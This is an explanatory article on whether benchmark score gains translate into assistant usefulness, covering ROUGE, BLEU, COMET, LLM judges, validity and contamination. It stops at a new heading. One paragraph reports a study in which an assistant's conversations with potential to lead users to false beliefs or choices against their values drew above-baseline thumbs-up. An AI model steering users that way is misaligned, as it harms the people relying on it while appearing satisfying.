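# Do gains on NLP benchmarks make chat assistants more useful?

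## What benchmarks measure and what "useful" means for an assistant

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that develops programs to work with human language, such as those that translate, summarise, answer questions or turn a table of figures into sentences. Researchers compare these programs using benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring rule, so systems built by different teams can be ranked against each other. Most people now use NLP through a chat assistant, a product in which a person makes free-form requests to a language model over one or more turns. Developers announce new models with tables of benchmark scores, and buyers tend to assume that the model with the higher scores will be more useful to its users.

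Suppose a company runs a chat assistant, and a supplier offers it a new model that scores two points higher than its current one on a news summarization benchmark. The product team has to decide whether users will notice the difference. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, surveyed recent papers that used CNN/DailyMail, a standard collection of news articles with summaries. The average improvement in those papers was 0.5 points, and a gap of around 5 points counts as large. A two-point gain could therefore be publishable, but how much the team can learn from it about users depends on what a point measures.

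### How the score comes about

The points in this case come from ROUGE, an automatic metric, which means a formula or program that scores an output without a human. ROUGE compares the system's summary with a reference, a summary of the same article that a person wrote. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that the two texts share, and ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of neighbouring words. Dividing the count by the number of words (or pairs) in the system's summary gives the precision, P. Dividing it by the number in the reference gives the recall, R. The score is the harmonic mean of the two,

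$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

and papers usually multiply it by 100.

Suppose the reference reads "Doctors say the drug cuts deaths by half", and one system writes a good paraphrase, "Physicians report that the medicine halves mortality". Only one of its seven words, "the", is among the reference's eight, so precision is 1/7, recall is 1/8, and ROUGE-1 is 2/15, or 13.3 points. No pair of adjacent words matches, so ROUGE-2 is zero. Another system writes "Doctors say the drug cuts costs by half", which is false. Seven of its eight words match, so its ROUGE-1 is 87.5, and five of its seven pairs match, so its ROUGE-2 is 71.4.

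BLEU, an older metric for translation, works in much the same way. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *BLEU*, started from the premise that a machine translation is better the closer it comes to a professional human one. Their program takes every run of one, two, three and four words in the machine's output and works out what fraction of them also occurs in the reference translations. It caps the credit for repetition: an output that consists of the word "the" seven times gets two matches out of seven, not seven, against "The cat is on the mat". The program then takes the geometric mean of the four fractions and multiplies it by a penalty for brevity, since a two-word output could otherwise score very well:

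$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here BP is 1 if the output is longer than the reference and $e^{1-r/c}$ otherwise, where c is the length of the output and r is the length of the reference. Scores range from 0 to 1, but a score means little by itself. On a test set of about 500 sentences, one human translator scored 0.3468 against four references and 0.2571 against two. The second score was lower because there were fewer references to match, though the translation was just as good.

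Papineni and colleagues acknowledged the weakness that the drug example exploits. A system that writes "East Asian economy" loses heavily if every reference happens to use "economy of East Asia", and they claimed only that BLEU should match human judgement on average over a whole test corpus. Their claim therefore covers system-level comparison, which ranks systems by their average scores over a test set, but not item-level comparison, which compares systems on each output or question. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) explains how researchers can check a metric against human ratings at either level. They can correlate the systems' average metric scores with their average human ratings, or calculate a correlation for each input separately and then average those correlations.

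A user, though, reads one summary at a time. An average gain of two points could mean that every summary improved by two points, or that six in ten improved by ten points and four in ten dropped by ten. In the second case, users might well notice that some summaries got worse.

Many benchmarks don't rely on counting words. Exam-style benchmarks have a right answer to each question and report model-alone accuracy, which is how often the model answers correctly when it gets the full test question directly. For open-ended requests, researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades or compares other models' responses. Neither method would penalize the paraphrase about the drug simply for its wording, but both score a response regardless of what anyone does with it.

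### Intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation

Intrinsic evaluation judges the output itself, by metric or human rating, while extrinsic evaluation tests whether the output helps someone do the task they wanted it for. The framework behind these terms goes back to Galliers and Spärck Jones (1993), *Evaluating natural language processing systems*, a technical report that grew into a book in 1996. *Coherent Approaches to Evaluation*, a workshop summary of a talk by Karen Sparck Jones, quotes the book's definitions, in which intrinsic criteria concern a system's own objective and extrinsic criteria concern its function, the part it plays in a larger "set-up" of people and purposes. For a translation program, the quality of the translation is an intrinsic criterion, and the ease with which human editors can correct it is an extrinsic one.

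Whether a measure is intrinsic or extrinsic depends on the system being evaluated. If the system is a translation program together with its editors, the speed at which they produce finished translations is an intrinsic measure. An extrinsic measure would be how useful those translations are to a reader, such as a scientist scanning the foreign literature.

Sparck Jones, in *Towards Better NLP System Evaluation* (1994), concluded that intrinsic tests have limited value for a general-purpose system and that evaluators need extrinsic tests in a variety of environments. This fits chat assistants rather well, although it predates them by decades. Summarising was one example, since a database query can have a correct answer but a summary can only be judged on its utility. Sparck Jones (2001), in *Automatic language and information processing*, went further and denied that a text has any natural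 summary apart from the use someone has for it. A lawyer and a commuter may want different summaries of the same article, and a benchmark with one reference per article gives the higher score to whichever version the reference's writer had in mind.

Some authors use "extrinsic" more loosely. *Evaluation of NLP Systems* (2010) describes an extrinsic test in which a component that analyses grammar is built into a search engine that answers questions, and the search engine is scored with and without it. This test needs no users, and the search engine's score is itself a benchmark score. An assistant's output contributes to a person's work or decision, so an extrinsic evaluation of an assistant has to include that person.

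### How developers make a chat assistant

Developers begin with pretraining, in which a network processes a very large body of text and learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. The resulting model is not yet an assistant. It may respond to one quiz question with another, because quiz questions in its training text usually come in lists (*What Broke & Why*, 2026). Developers next use instruction tuning, which trains the model further on examples of instructions with good responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains it towards responses that people preferred. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used both methods for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A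 separate network, the reward model, learned from the rankings to score each response, so that the difference between two scores is the log odds that a contractor would prefer one response to the other. OpenAI then trained the language model to produce responses with high scores. Developers now usually add a stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the answer to a maths problem is right or the code passes its tests.

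### What "useful" means

Usefulness is how much better off a person is with the assistant than without it, in result, time or effort. A clumsy summary of a 200-page report can therefore be more useful than a flawless summary of a two-paragraph email. The report summary may save its reader a day if it points to the right chapter, whereas the email is so quick to read that summarizing it saves almost nothing.

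Output quality, by contrast, is a property of the text, and a rater can judge it without knowing who asked or why. A preference vote is a person's choice between two responses to the same request, which someone else may have made. Ouyang and colleagues wanted models that help users solve their tasks, but their main measure was ratings from contractors who had not written the prompts and who, they acknowledge, could misjudge what the user intended. Even people who vote on responses to their own requests generally do so before using either one. Someone with a tax question, for example, might prefer the clearer of two explanations and learn only months later which was right.

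Satisfaction is the user's feeling about the exchange, which products often record as a thumbs-up, and it should be kept separate from usefulness. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for the potential to lead users to false beliefs, to value judgements that were not really theirs, or to actions that went against their own values. Among conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential of this kind had thumbs-up rates above the baseline. The researchers could mostly see only the transcripts and not what happened afterwards, so these users may have come to no harm, but the finding still makes a thumbs-up a poor measure of whether the result was good.

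Researchers easily switch between terms such as satisfaction, preference and usefulness. In *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) present benchmarks as a way to anticipate "real-world user satisfaction", but the data they collected were preference votes. Paid annotators compared conversations with Meta's Llama 2 chat models to those with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and marked which they preferred on a seven-point scale, for more than 13,000 samples. Such votes are evidence about usefulness and can be gathered in bulk, but they don't show whether anyone got more done.

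### Four steps from a score to usefulness

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap", in which benchmark results often seem to overstate a system's practical utility because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real tasks. For the product team, this gap could arise in four places, because concluding from a two-point gain that users are better off requires all of the following to be true.

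1. The score tracks quality on the test task. Systems with a higher ROUGE score should be systems whose summaries careful readers rate higher. The evidence comes from studies that gather human ratings of the same outputs and compare the two rankings. A common statistic is Kendall's τ. Leaving ties aside, it is the number of pairs of systems that the metric and the raters put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the number of all pairs. A value of 1 means full agreement and 0 means no relation. This step can fail badly. Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, found that people overwhelmingly preferred summaries from GPT-3, which had only a description of the task to go on, to those of models that had trained on large summarisation datasets. Automatic metrics could not reliably evaluate the GPT-3 summaries,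 so a product team that went by metrics that year had no dependable way of seeing the improvement.

2. Quality on the test task carries over to what people ask. Summarising made up 4.2% of the prompts in one of the datasets that Ouyang and colleagues drew from OpenAI's customers, so most of the benefit to users would have to come from the new model being better at other things as well. Whether a gain on one task is a sign of gains elsewhere is a matter of test validity and of the statistics of prediction. Three kinds of evidence bear on it: records of real requests, comparisons of benchmark scores with preference votes across many models, and training experiments in which researchers raise a model's benchmark scores and then look at how it does as an assistant.

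3. Better responses lead to better results for the person. In her 2001 paper Sparck Jones found a similar assumption hidden in evaluations of speech recognition, where researchers took it for granted that better performance on a subtask brings better performance on the whole task. Her counterexample was searching for recordings by means of their transcripts. Once the transcripts are fairly good, the search method matters far more than further gains in transcription, and someone who is only skimming may not care about small differences. With an assistant, a person can also leave a crucial detail out of the question, or disbelieve a correct answer. The evidence here comes from experiments with readers and editors, from trials of professional work, and from laboratory studies of user-with-model accuracy, which is how often a person who consults the model ends up with the correct answer. Researchers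 can set that figure beside the model-alone accuracy on the same questions.

4. The tested model behaves like the deployed product. Most benchmark runs reach a model through its API, the programming interface that developers use, without the consumer product around it. As Bengio and colleagues point out, GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 reports some worse responses than before to users who talk about suicide and self-harm. The company largely dealt with these by changing the system prompt of claude.ai, the standing instructions that come before each conversation, so a test without that prompt would miss the repair. The two models also share the same weights, but Fable 5, the one on general release, has extra safeguards. Where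 its safety classifiers trigger, Anthropic reports, it scores about as well as a different model, Claude Opus 4.8. Observation of deployed products is the main evidence on this step.

Some study designs test several steps at once. A company could give half of its staff the older model and half the newer one, inside the real product, and measure how much work each group gets done. That would answer the product team's question directly, without ROUGE. But if the two groups did equally well, the team couldn't tell from the trial alone whether the summaries were no better, staff seldom asked for them, or better summaries made no difference to their work. Such a trial also takes weeks or months, and the supplier may have released another model by the time it ends.

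## Why a gain might carry over, and why it might not

If the product team can't wait for a trial, it has to judge from the score alone whether a better summariser will also be better at the other things its users ask for. The team has good statistical reason to expect that it will, because models that do well on one test usually do well on others.

### The case for a general ability

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, collected the scores of 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. Models that scored higher on one test tended to score higher on the others. Psychologists have observed the same pattern in people for over a century, and many explain it by a general factor of intelligence that contributes to performance on every test.

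Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, measured how much of the variation in models' benchmark scores a few numbers could capture. They studied 77 models from 21 families (sets of related models of different sizes) on benchmarks ranging from school maths to programming. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most across the models, then the next such sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The first component was roughly an average of all the benchmarks and explained nearly 80% of the variation. The top three together explained about 97%.

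If that first component reflects a single ability, a higher ROUGE score may mean that the new model has more of it, which would help users with requests that appear in no benchmark. The components did predict performance on some quite different tasks. Ruan and colleagues related them to scores on agent tests, in which a model takes many steps towards a goal, and accurately predicted GPT-4's performance using only models weaker than GPT-3.5.

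Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, turned the idea of a general ability into an equation. They gave each model m a single capability C, gave each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumed that

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty therefore scores 50%. They fitted this to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The resulting capabilities explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of models' time horizons, a measure of how long a task takes people if a model can complete it at a given success rate. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions, explained 75% by themselves.

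Newer models show much the same thing. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) used July 2026 scores for 96 model configurations (a model at a particular reasoning setting) on 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work or multi-step tool use. Zhu tried to predict each of those four from the other eleven benchmarks. A plain average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation. The eleven always included the other three work-like benchmarks, which made the prediction easier.

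Researchers disagree about how many abilities underlie benchmark scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor was enough to account for the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks, whereas Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, kept five for 19 sets of reasoning puzzles. A bigger problem for the product team is that nearly all of these studies use another test score as the outcome. Schaeffer and colleagues did find a dominant factor that benchmarks share with human preference votes, but they studied only four models.

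### What a benchmark is a test of

Construct validity is how well a score reflects what the test claims to measure. A maths benchmark made of long word problems, for instance, is partly a reading test. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences, and only 53.4% of the articles presenting them gave any evidence of construct validity. One of their examples is AIME, an American mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its setters choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score wouldn't predict how well a model handles the awkward numbers in someone's accounts.

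Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that no fixed dataset could measure general ability. They consider GLUE, which its creators presented as a general test of language understanding, a jumble of language tasks. In their view, researchers assemble such collections from whatever is easily available, without a theory of the ability being tested.

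The correlations in the previous section are a partial answer to this. If one ability drives performance on nearly everything, an arbitrary set of tasks will measure it about as well as a carefully chosen set. But the correlations cover only the kinds of task found in benchmarks, and much of what people ask an assistant may not be among them.

Bowman and Dahl (2021) say in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that any clear improvement on a fully valid benchmark should carry over to any other reasonable test data for the same task and the same kind of text. They know of no simple way to check whether a benchmark meets this demanding standard. Even if a news-summary benchmark met it, a gain there would give the product team no direct evidence about help with a difficult email.

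To learn about other tasks, the team would need to know the benchmark's predictive validity, which is how well its scores predict performance on those tasks. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, measured this for four popular tests of common sense, including HellaSwag, in which a model picks the plausible continuation of an everyday situation. They ran 23 models on these tests and on eight other tasks that depend on unstated knowledge, such as recognising sarcasm or an indirect request. Then they checked whether adding the commonsense scores improved predictions for a family of models left out of the fitting, compared with using model size and tests of grammar and academic knowledge alone.

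The scores helped most in predicting results on two of the eight tasks, one about people's false beliefs and one about whether a sequence of physical events is plausible. They also helped consistently with presupposition, the things a sentence takes for granted. For three other tasks the result depended on the scoring method, and sarcasm and a test of social and emotional reasoning remained hard to predict. Some tasks were very small, one with 31 items, and random error in small tests lowers correlations, so the benchmarks may predict better than the study suggests. Still, this is a weak result for tests that are supposed to measure a broad everyday skill, and cleaned-up versions of the same benchmarks did no better.

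### Test conditions and real use

Ecological validity is the degree to which findings hold in naturally occurring situations. de Vries, Bahdanau and Manning (2020), in *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces*, asked how far better benchmark scores lead to more useful interfaces, and listed five common ways in which benchmarks depart from real use:

- computer-generated language
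- artificial tasks
- participants who would never use the product
- scripts that steer what participants say
- conversations of a single turn

Their example of the wrong participants is a dataset of questions about photographs. Its creators partly wanted to help blind people, but they collected the questions from sighted workers, whom they told to stump "a smart robot". A blind person would ask because they needed the answer, such as what a label says. Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in their review used complete real-world tasks. It can also matter whether a model is used through an API or a chatbot interface, which Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) treat as another part of ecological validity in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*.

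Even if every item in a benchmark is realistic, the mix may not match what users ask for. Suppose a benchmark consists of summarising tasks and factual questions, while the company's users mostly want open-ended help, such as advice or feedback on a draft. The new model improves as follows.

| Kind of request | Weight in the benchmark | Weight in use | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising | 0.6 | 0.1 | 10 |
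| Factual questions | 0.4 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Open-ended help | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |

Multiplying each gain by its weight and adding up gives

$$\text{benchmark: } 0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 5 = 8$$

$$\text{use: } 0.1 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 5 + 0.7 \times 0 = 2$$

so three quarters of the gain disappears. Now suppose the new model is also 3 points worse at open-ended help. The benchmark gain is still 8, but the gain in use is 2 − 0.7 × 3 = −0.1, and users are on average slightly worse off. (This assumes that a point is worth the same on every kind of request.)

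A strong general ability would make such a lopsided pattern unlikely, since open-ended help would improve along with the rest. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) describes another remedy, a method that learns a weight for each benchmark question so that the resulting ranking of models matches people's preferences. Reweighting can correct the balance between summarising and factual questions, but it can't add information about open-ended help unless some of the existing questions happen to track it.

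Benchmark scores also leave out speed, price and energy use, which matter to users. *Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) makes this point about leaderboards, which publicly rank models by score alone. In its example, a simple model gets 81% on a task and the best model gets 92%. Some users may badly want a light, fast model that gets 85%, but it would not top the leaderboard. If the product team's new model takes half a minute longer to answer every quick question, slightly better answers may not make up for the delay.

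### Seen items and optimising to the test

Contamination occurs when a model's training data include the test items. It can happen unintentionally, because many benchmarks are public and people discuss the questions and answers online. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) compares this to a student receiving the question paper before the exam. If a user asks for a fact, a memorised answer works just as well, but a memorised answer to one arithmetic problem does not help someone with different numbers. Bean and colleagues note that models did markedly worse on newly written questions like those in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and they think contamination is the likely reason.

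A score can also overstate a model's ability when nobody has seen the test items. Suppose a developer trains 20 equally good versions of a model, and chance moves each version's score up or down with a standard deviation of one point. The highest of the 20 scores will average about 1.9 points above the true level. A developer who announces that version will report a gain almost as large as the product team's two points through luck alone. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky note that repeated submissions allow this kind of tuning even against a private test set, although they cite other researchers who consider the problem overblown.

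Much the same thing happens across a whole research field. Bean and colleagues describe how researchers keep the techniques that do well on a popular benchmark and drop the others, so over the years the surviving techniques come to suit that benchmark in particular. Small gains are the most exposed to this. Bowman and Dahl estimate that it takes a few thousand test items to detect a rise from 80% to 81% reliably, and about a hundred times as many for a rise from 98% to 98.1%. Yet only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with any estimate of uncertainty or statistical test. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that scores remain informative but need extra auditing once people use them to select models.

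### Choosing between two similar models

Suppose none of these problems is serious, and the benchmark score has a correlation of 0.9 with usefulness across a varied collection of models. The correlation would still be weaker among similar models, and the product team is choosing between two good recent ones.

To see by how much, assume that usefulness rises in a straight line with the score and that models scatter around the line by the same amount everywhere. If the standard deviation of the scores falls to a fraction u of what it was, the scatter stays the same while the differences that the score can explain get smaller. The correlation falls from r to

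$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

With r = 0.9 and a spread one fifth as wide, this is 0.18 divided by the square root of 0.2224, or about 0.38.

A correlation is hard to turn into a decision, so it helps to ask how often the higher-scoring of two models is also the more useful one. If both quantities are normally distributed and the two models are a random pair from the collection, the probability is

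$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

For a correlation of 0.9 this is about 86%. For 0.38 it is about 62%, where tossing a coin would give 50%. (Where a study reports Kendall's τ and there are no ties, the probability is simply (1 + τ)/2, with no need for the normal distribution.)

These figures are averages over all pairs, and a large lead predicts usefulness much better than a small one. In the varied collection, a model that leads by two standard deviations is almost certain to be more useful, while one that leads by a fifth of a standard deviation is more useful only about 61% of the time. The team should therefore give a large jump between generations much more weight than a two-point gain.

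Much of the strength of published correlations comes from including models of widely varying ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and warns that the figure depends on which models are in the sample. Its data on time horizons run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two correctly. Kearns's sample had 4,395 models of very different sizes. The average correlation between the 19 sets of puzzles was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that model size could predict.

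In Zhu's data, a model's release date explained about half of the variation in the general factor. Zhu then removed the trend over time from every benchmark, and the factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. That estimate is very imprecise, and its interval includes no fall. The trend reflects real improvement in later models, but it helps little when comparing two models from the same month. Zhu advises buyers to compare models within one release window.

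### What happens when a developer raises a score

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two ways to explain why scores on different benchmarks could rise together. In a "deep" world, there is one underlying ability, and a developer who improves it makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities that each take their own work to improve, and scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers do all of the work. The correlations would look almost the same in both worlds, so no amount of data on existing models would settle which explanation is right.

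In the deep world, the product team can conclude from a gain in summarising that the assistant is better. In the contingent world, it can conclude this only if the supplier has also been working on everything else, because an assistant whose supplier worked only on summarising would be no better at other tasks.

Epoch AI sees slight evidence for the contingent world. The second-largest component in its data, after the general one, separates Anthropic's Claude models from others. Claude models are better at agentic tasks than their general level would suggest, and worse at vision and advanced maths. This component is only borderline statistically significant. Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in their equation's errors, with some Claude models doing better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images.

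Even if scores and usefulness are highly correlated across models, a gain in score may do nothing for users. Suppose that usefulness depends only on general ability, and that the score is the sum of general ability and skill specific to the test. Suppose also that the two are unrelated across models, with standard deviations of 10 points for ability and 3 for test-specific skill. The correlation between score and usefulness is then 10/√(10² + 3²), or about 0.96. A developer who adds five points of test-specific skill, for example by training on similar questions, raises the score by five points without making the model more useful. If that training also makes the model worse at open-ended help, the score rises while usefulness falls.

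The correlation between benchmark scores and usefulness comes from models built in the usual variety of ways. It may not hold for a new model whose score rose for some other reason. To find out how a particular way of raising the score affects users, researchers need to train a model that way and compare it with an untouched copy.

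## Do automatic scores agree with human ratings of summaries, data descriptions and translations?

The product team's first assumption is that a higher ROUGE score means better summaries, and researchers have studied this kind of assumption more than any other part of the question. They mostly work at the system level, correlating systems' average scores with their average human ratings. The usual statistic is Pearson's r, which is 1 if plotting the ratings against the scores gives a rising straight line, and 0 if there is no linear trend. Its square, R², is the share of the variation in ratings that a fitted straight line explains.

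Such a study has only one data point per system, often ten to twenty in total, no matter how many sentences people rate, so one unusual system can change the result a great deal.

### Translation

Most of the evidence is about translation, because WMT, an annual machine translation conference, collects human ratings of competing systems and runs a contest between metrics.

*Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) looked at seven entries in a 2005 evaluation of Arabic-to-English translation. Two judges scored each sentence from 1 to 5 for fluency and for adequacy, which is how much of the reference translation's meaning it kept. The entry the judges rated highest came sixth on BLEU. R² between BLEU and adequacy was 0.14 across all seven entries, but 0.87 when that entry was excluded.

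The odd entry was partly human work. English speakers had chosen among machine translations of each phrase and edited the result, so it contained natural paraphrases that BLEU gives no credit for. Where the reference said that an Iranian politician would boycott a conference, this entry said he "will not attend". A competing entry did not make clear that he was staying away, yet it matched about as many word sequences in the reference.

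The other six entries all used the same statistical method and the same training texts, and most of their developers had tuned them to raise BLEU. Callison-Burch and colleagues suspected that BLEU only worked among systems of one kind, so they compared Systran, which translates by rules, with a statistical system. They had weakened the statistical system by training it on 1/64 of the available data, which left its BLEU score just above Systran's. Three judges then rated 300 sentences from each, and Systran did far better than expected from its BLEU score. The researchers recommended using BLEU to follow changes to one system or to compare systems that work in similar ways.

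This is compatible with the earlier point that correlations weaken among models of similar quality. A metric does best with systems that work alike but differ a lot in quality. It does worst with systems that work differently and are about equally good, which may well describe two suppliers' current models that a team is choosing between.

Outlier systems can also inflate a metric's correlation with human ratings. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, reanalysed WMT's 2019 data, in which people had rated translations from 0 to 100. Across 22 English-to-German systems, BLEU's correlation with the ratings was 0.97, but it fell to 0.81 when two outliers were removed. For English to Kazakh, removing outliers lowered it from 0.85 to 0.58. One metric that compares the translation directly with the original fell from 0.92 to −0.01 in English to German, so its correlation had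 come entirely from the outliers. Outliers can also lower the correlation. In Gujarati to English, most metrics had scored the outlier too high, and BLEU's correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.97 without it.

When four systems are nearly equal in quality, the correlation between metric scores and human ratings is mostly noise. Mathur and colleagues found that it was erratic for any four neighbouring systems. In German to English, BLEU agreed perfectly with the ratings for the systems ranked second to fifth, but ordered the top four in the opposite way (a correlation of −1). Some researchers had concluded from the same data that metrics fail for the best systems, because the correlation among the top four was sometimes negative, but correlations this noisy are weak evidence for that.

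### How large a difference people agree with

A developer usually has two systems to compare, so a more practical test is how often the metric and the raters rank them in the same order. This is called pairwise accuracy, and random guessing would score 50%. Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021) calculated it in *To Ship or Not to Ship* from Microsoft's own records, which covered 4,380 systems, 101 languages and 2.3 million human judgements. Paid bilingual raters saw the original and the translation but no reference, so they could not reward a translation just for resembling the reference. BLEU agreed with the raters' ranking in 74.6% of 3,344 pairs of systems.

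COMET, the best metric in the comparison, was right for 83.4% of pairs. It is a learned metric. Its developers took a neural network already trained on text in about 100 languages and trained it further to predict human ratings of translations. Unlike BLEU, it can give credit for a paraphrase. Its advantage was largest on transcripts of parliamentary debates. Among the 78 pairs of these that raters could reliably tell apart, COMET was right for 93.6% and BLEU for 61.5%. Across all kinds of text, BLEU was right for 88.2% of such pairs, so a metric that is accurate overall can be much less reliable on a particular kind of text.

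How far to trust a lead depends on its size. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, extended the Microsoft data to 6,530 pairs and fitted a curve to show how accuracy rises with the difference in score. These are the differences that each metric needs for a given accuracy:

| Metric | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.78 | 1.39 | 2.34 | never |
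| chrF (matches runs of characters) | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.63 | 3.05 |
| COMET-22 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.94 |

The BLEU figures may be optimistic. In the raw data, accuracy reached 80% only at a difference of about 3.5 points and was still under 90% at 6 points. Mathur and colleagues similarly found in WMT's data that raters saw no reliable difference between the systems in more than half of the pairs with a statistically significant BLEU difference of up to 3 points.

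On the fitted curve, a two-point BLEU gain agrees with human ratings about 77% of the time on average. Agreement was about 90% when one system was an improved version of the other, but only about 55% when different teams had built the two systems. Kocmi and colleagues therefore advise against ever using BLEU or chrF to compare unrelated systems.

Even the 90% may be too high because of how Microsoft chose which models to test. Its developers relied mainly on BLEU and sent a new version to human raters only if its BLEU score had gone up. Raters never saw versions they would have liked despite a lower score, so those versions could not count against BLEU. In the 2021 data, among pairs that raters could tell apart, BLEU agreed with raters on 99.4% of comparisons between Microsoft's own successive models, the best of any metric, but on only 90.7% of comparisons with other companies' systems.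 COMET agreed with raters on about 98% of both. The researchers took this as indirect evidence that BLEU had led Microsoft to throw away better models. They would have needed ratings of the rejected models to be certain.

Agreement also fell over time. BLEU's pairwise accuracy was 73.9% on comparisons from 2019 to 2021 and 61.3% on those from 2022 and 2023, and every other metric's accuracy fell too. This may be because newer systems are closer in quality, but the test texts and the rating procedure had also changed. Almost none of the systems were large language models, so the thresholds in the table may not apply to today's assistants.

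These thresholds are often described, slightly misleadingly, as the difference that people notice. In Microsoft's procedure, about five raters together judged some 500 sentences from each system, and the comparison was between averages. A difference that emerges from 500 sentences may be invisible to someone who reads one. A statistical test on the scores doesn't show whether people would notice a difference either, since even a trivial difference becomes significant with a large enough test set.

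### Language models as judges of translation

In recent years, LLM judges have been the best automatic raters at the system level. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) compared 48 automatic raters on 16 language pairs, with about 20 translation systems for each. They used a version of pairwise accuracy that accounts for how certain each ranking is. On the 14 language pairs with references, GPT-4.1 scored 0.849, chrF 0.789 and BLEU 0.770. COMET-22 scored 0.709, below BLEU, although its family of metrics had easily beaten BLEU in 2021.

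This is partly because developers had begun to optimise for learned metrics. A translation program can produce many candidate translations and keep the one that a metric scores highest, which raises the score whether or not a reader would prefer the result. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned about this and said that the human ranking would replace the automatic one. When Lavie and colleagues repeated their analysis on a selection of systems to allow for such optimisation, COMET-22 rose to 0.770, level with BLEU, so optimisation does not fully explain why COMET-22 lost its earlier lead. The 2025 texts were also longer and deliberately hard, and the languages were more varied.

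The automatic raters ranked differently when they were scored on individual passages, by how often they agreed with a person on which of two translations was better or that the two were equally good. GPT-4.1 scored 0.489, below chrF at 0.554. A control metric that uses only the translation, without the original passage, scored 0.494. Automatic raters are also poor at finding errors. According to *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), the best ones in 2025 achieved an F1 of 9–13% when marking the faulty stretches of text, compared with 47% for human annotators.

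By 2026 LLM judges were ahead at both the system level and the item level. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team on its translation models, reproduces WMT's results for eight translation directions. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.924 at the system level, against 0.890 for chrF and 0.862 for COMET-22. Its item-level correlation was 0.736, against 0.601 for chrF. These figures are not directly comparable with the 2025 ones, because WMT (2026) used a new item-level statistic and different references. The 2026 references were machine translations that people had corrected or a program had selected, while professionals wrote the 2025 references from scratch.

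Automatic scores often disagree with human ratings of individual items partly because human raters disagree with each other. Tencent's team asked ten professional annotators to score 651 translations between Chinese and English. Their scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points on a 100-point scale. For pairs of translations of the same text, the average annotator agreed with a panel of experts about which was better only 54.7% of the time, while Tencent's own LLM judge agreed 59.9% of the time. Averaging over hundreds of sentences cancels much of this noise, so a metric can rank systems well even if its scores for individual translations are unreliable.

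The evidence is much more limited for languages with little digital text. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026), for example, Claude scored highest on automatic metrics for Hausa, but people preferred GPT-4o. The study compared only three systems, so this disagreement could easily be chance.

### Descriptions of data

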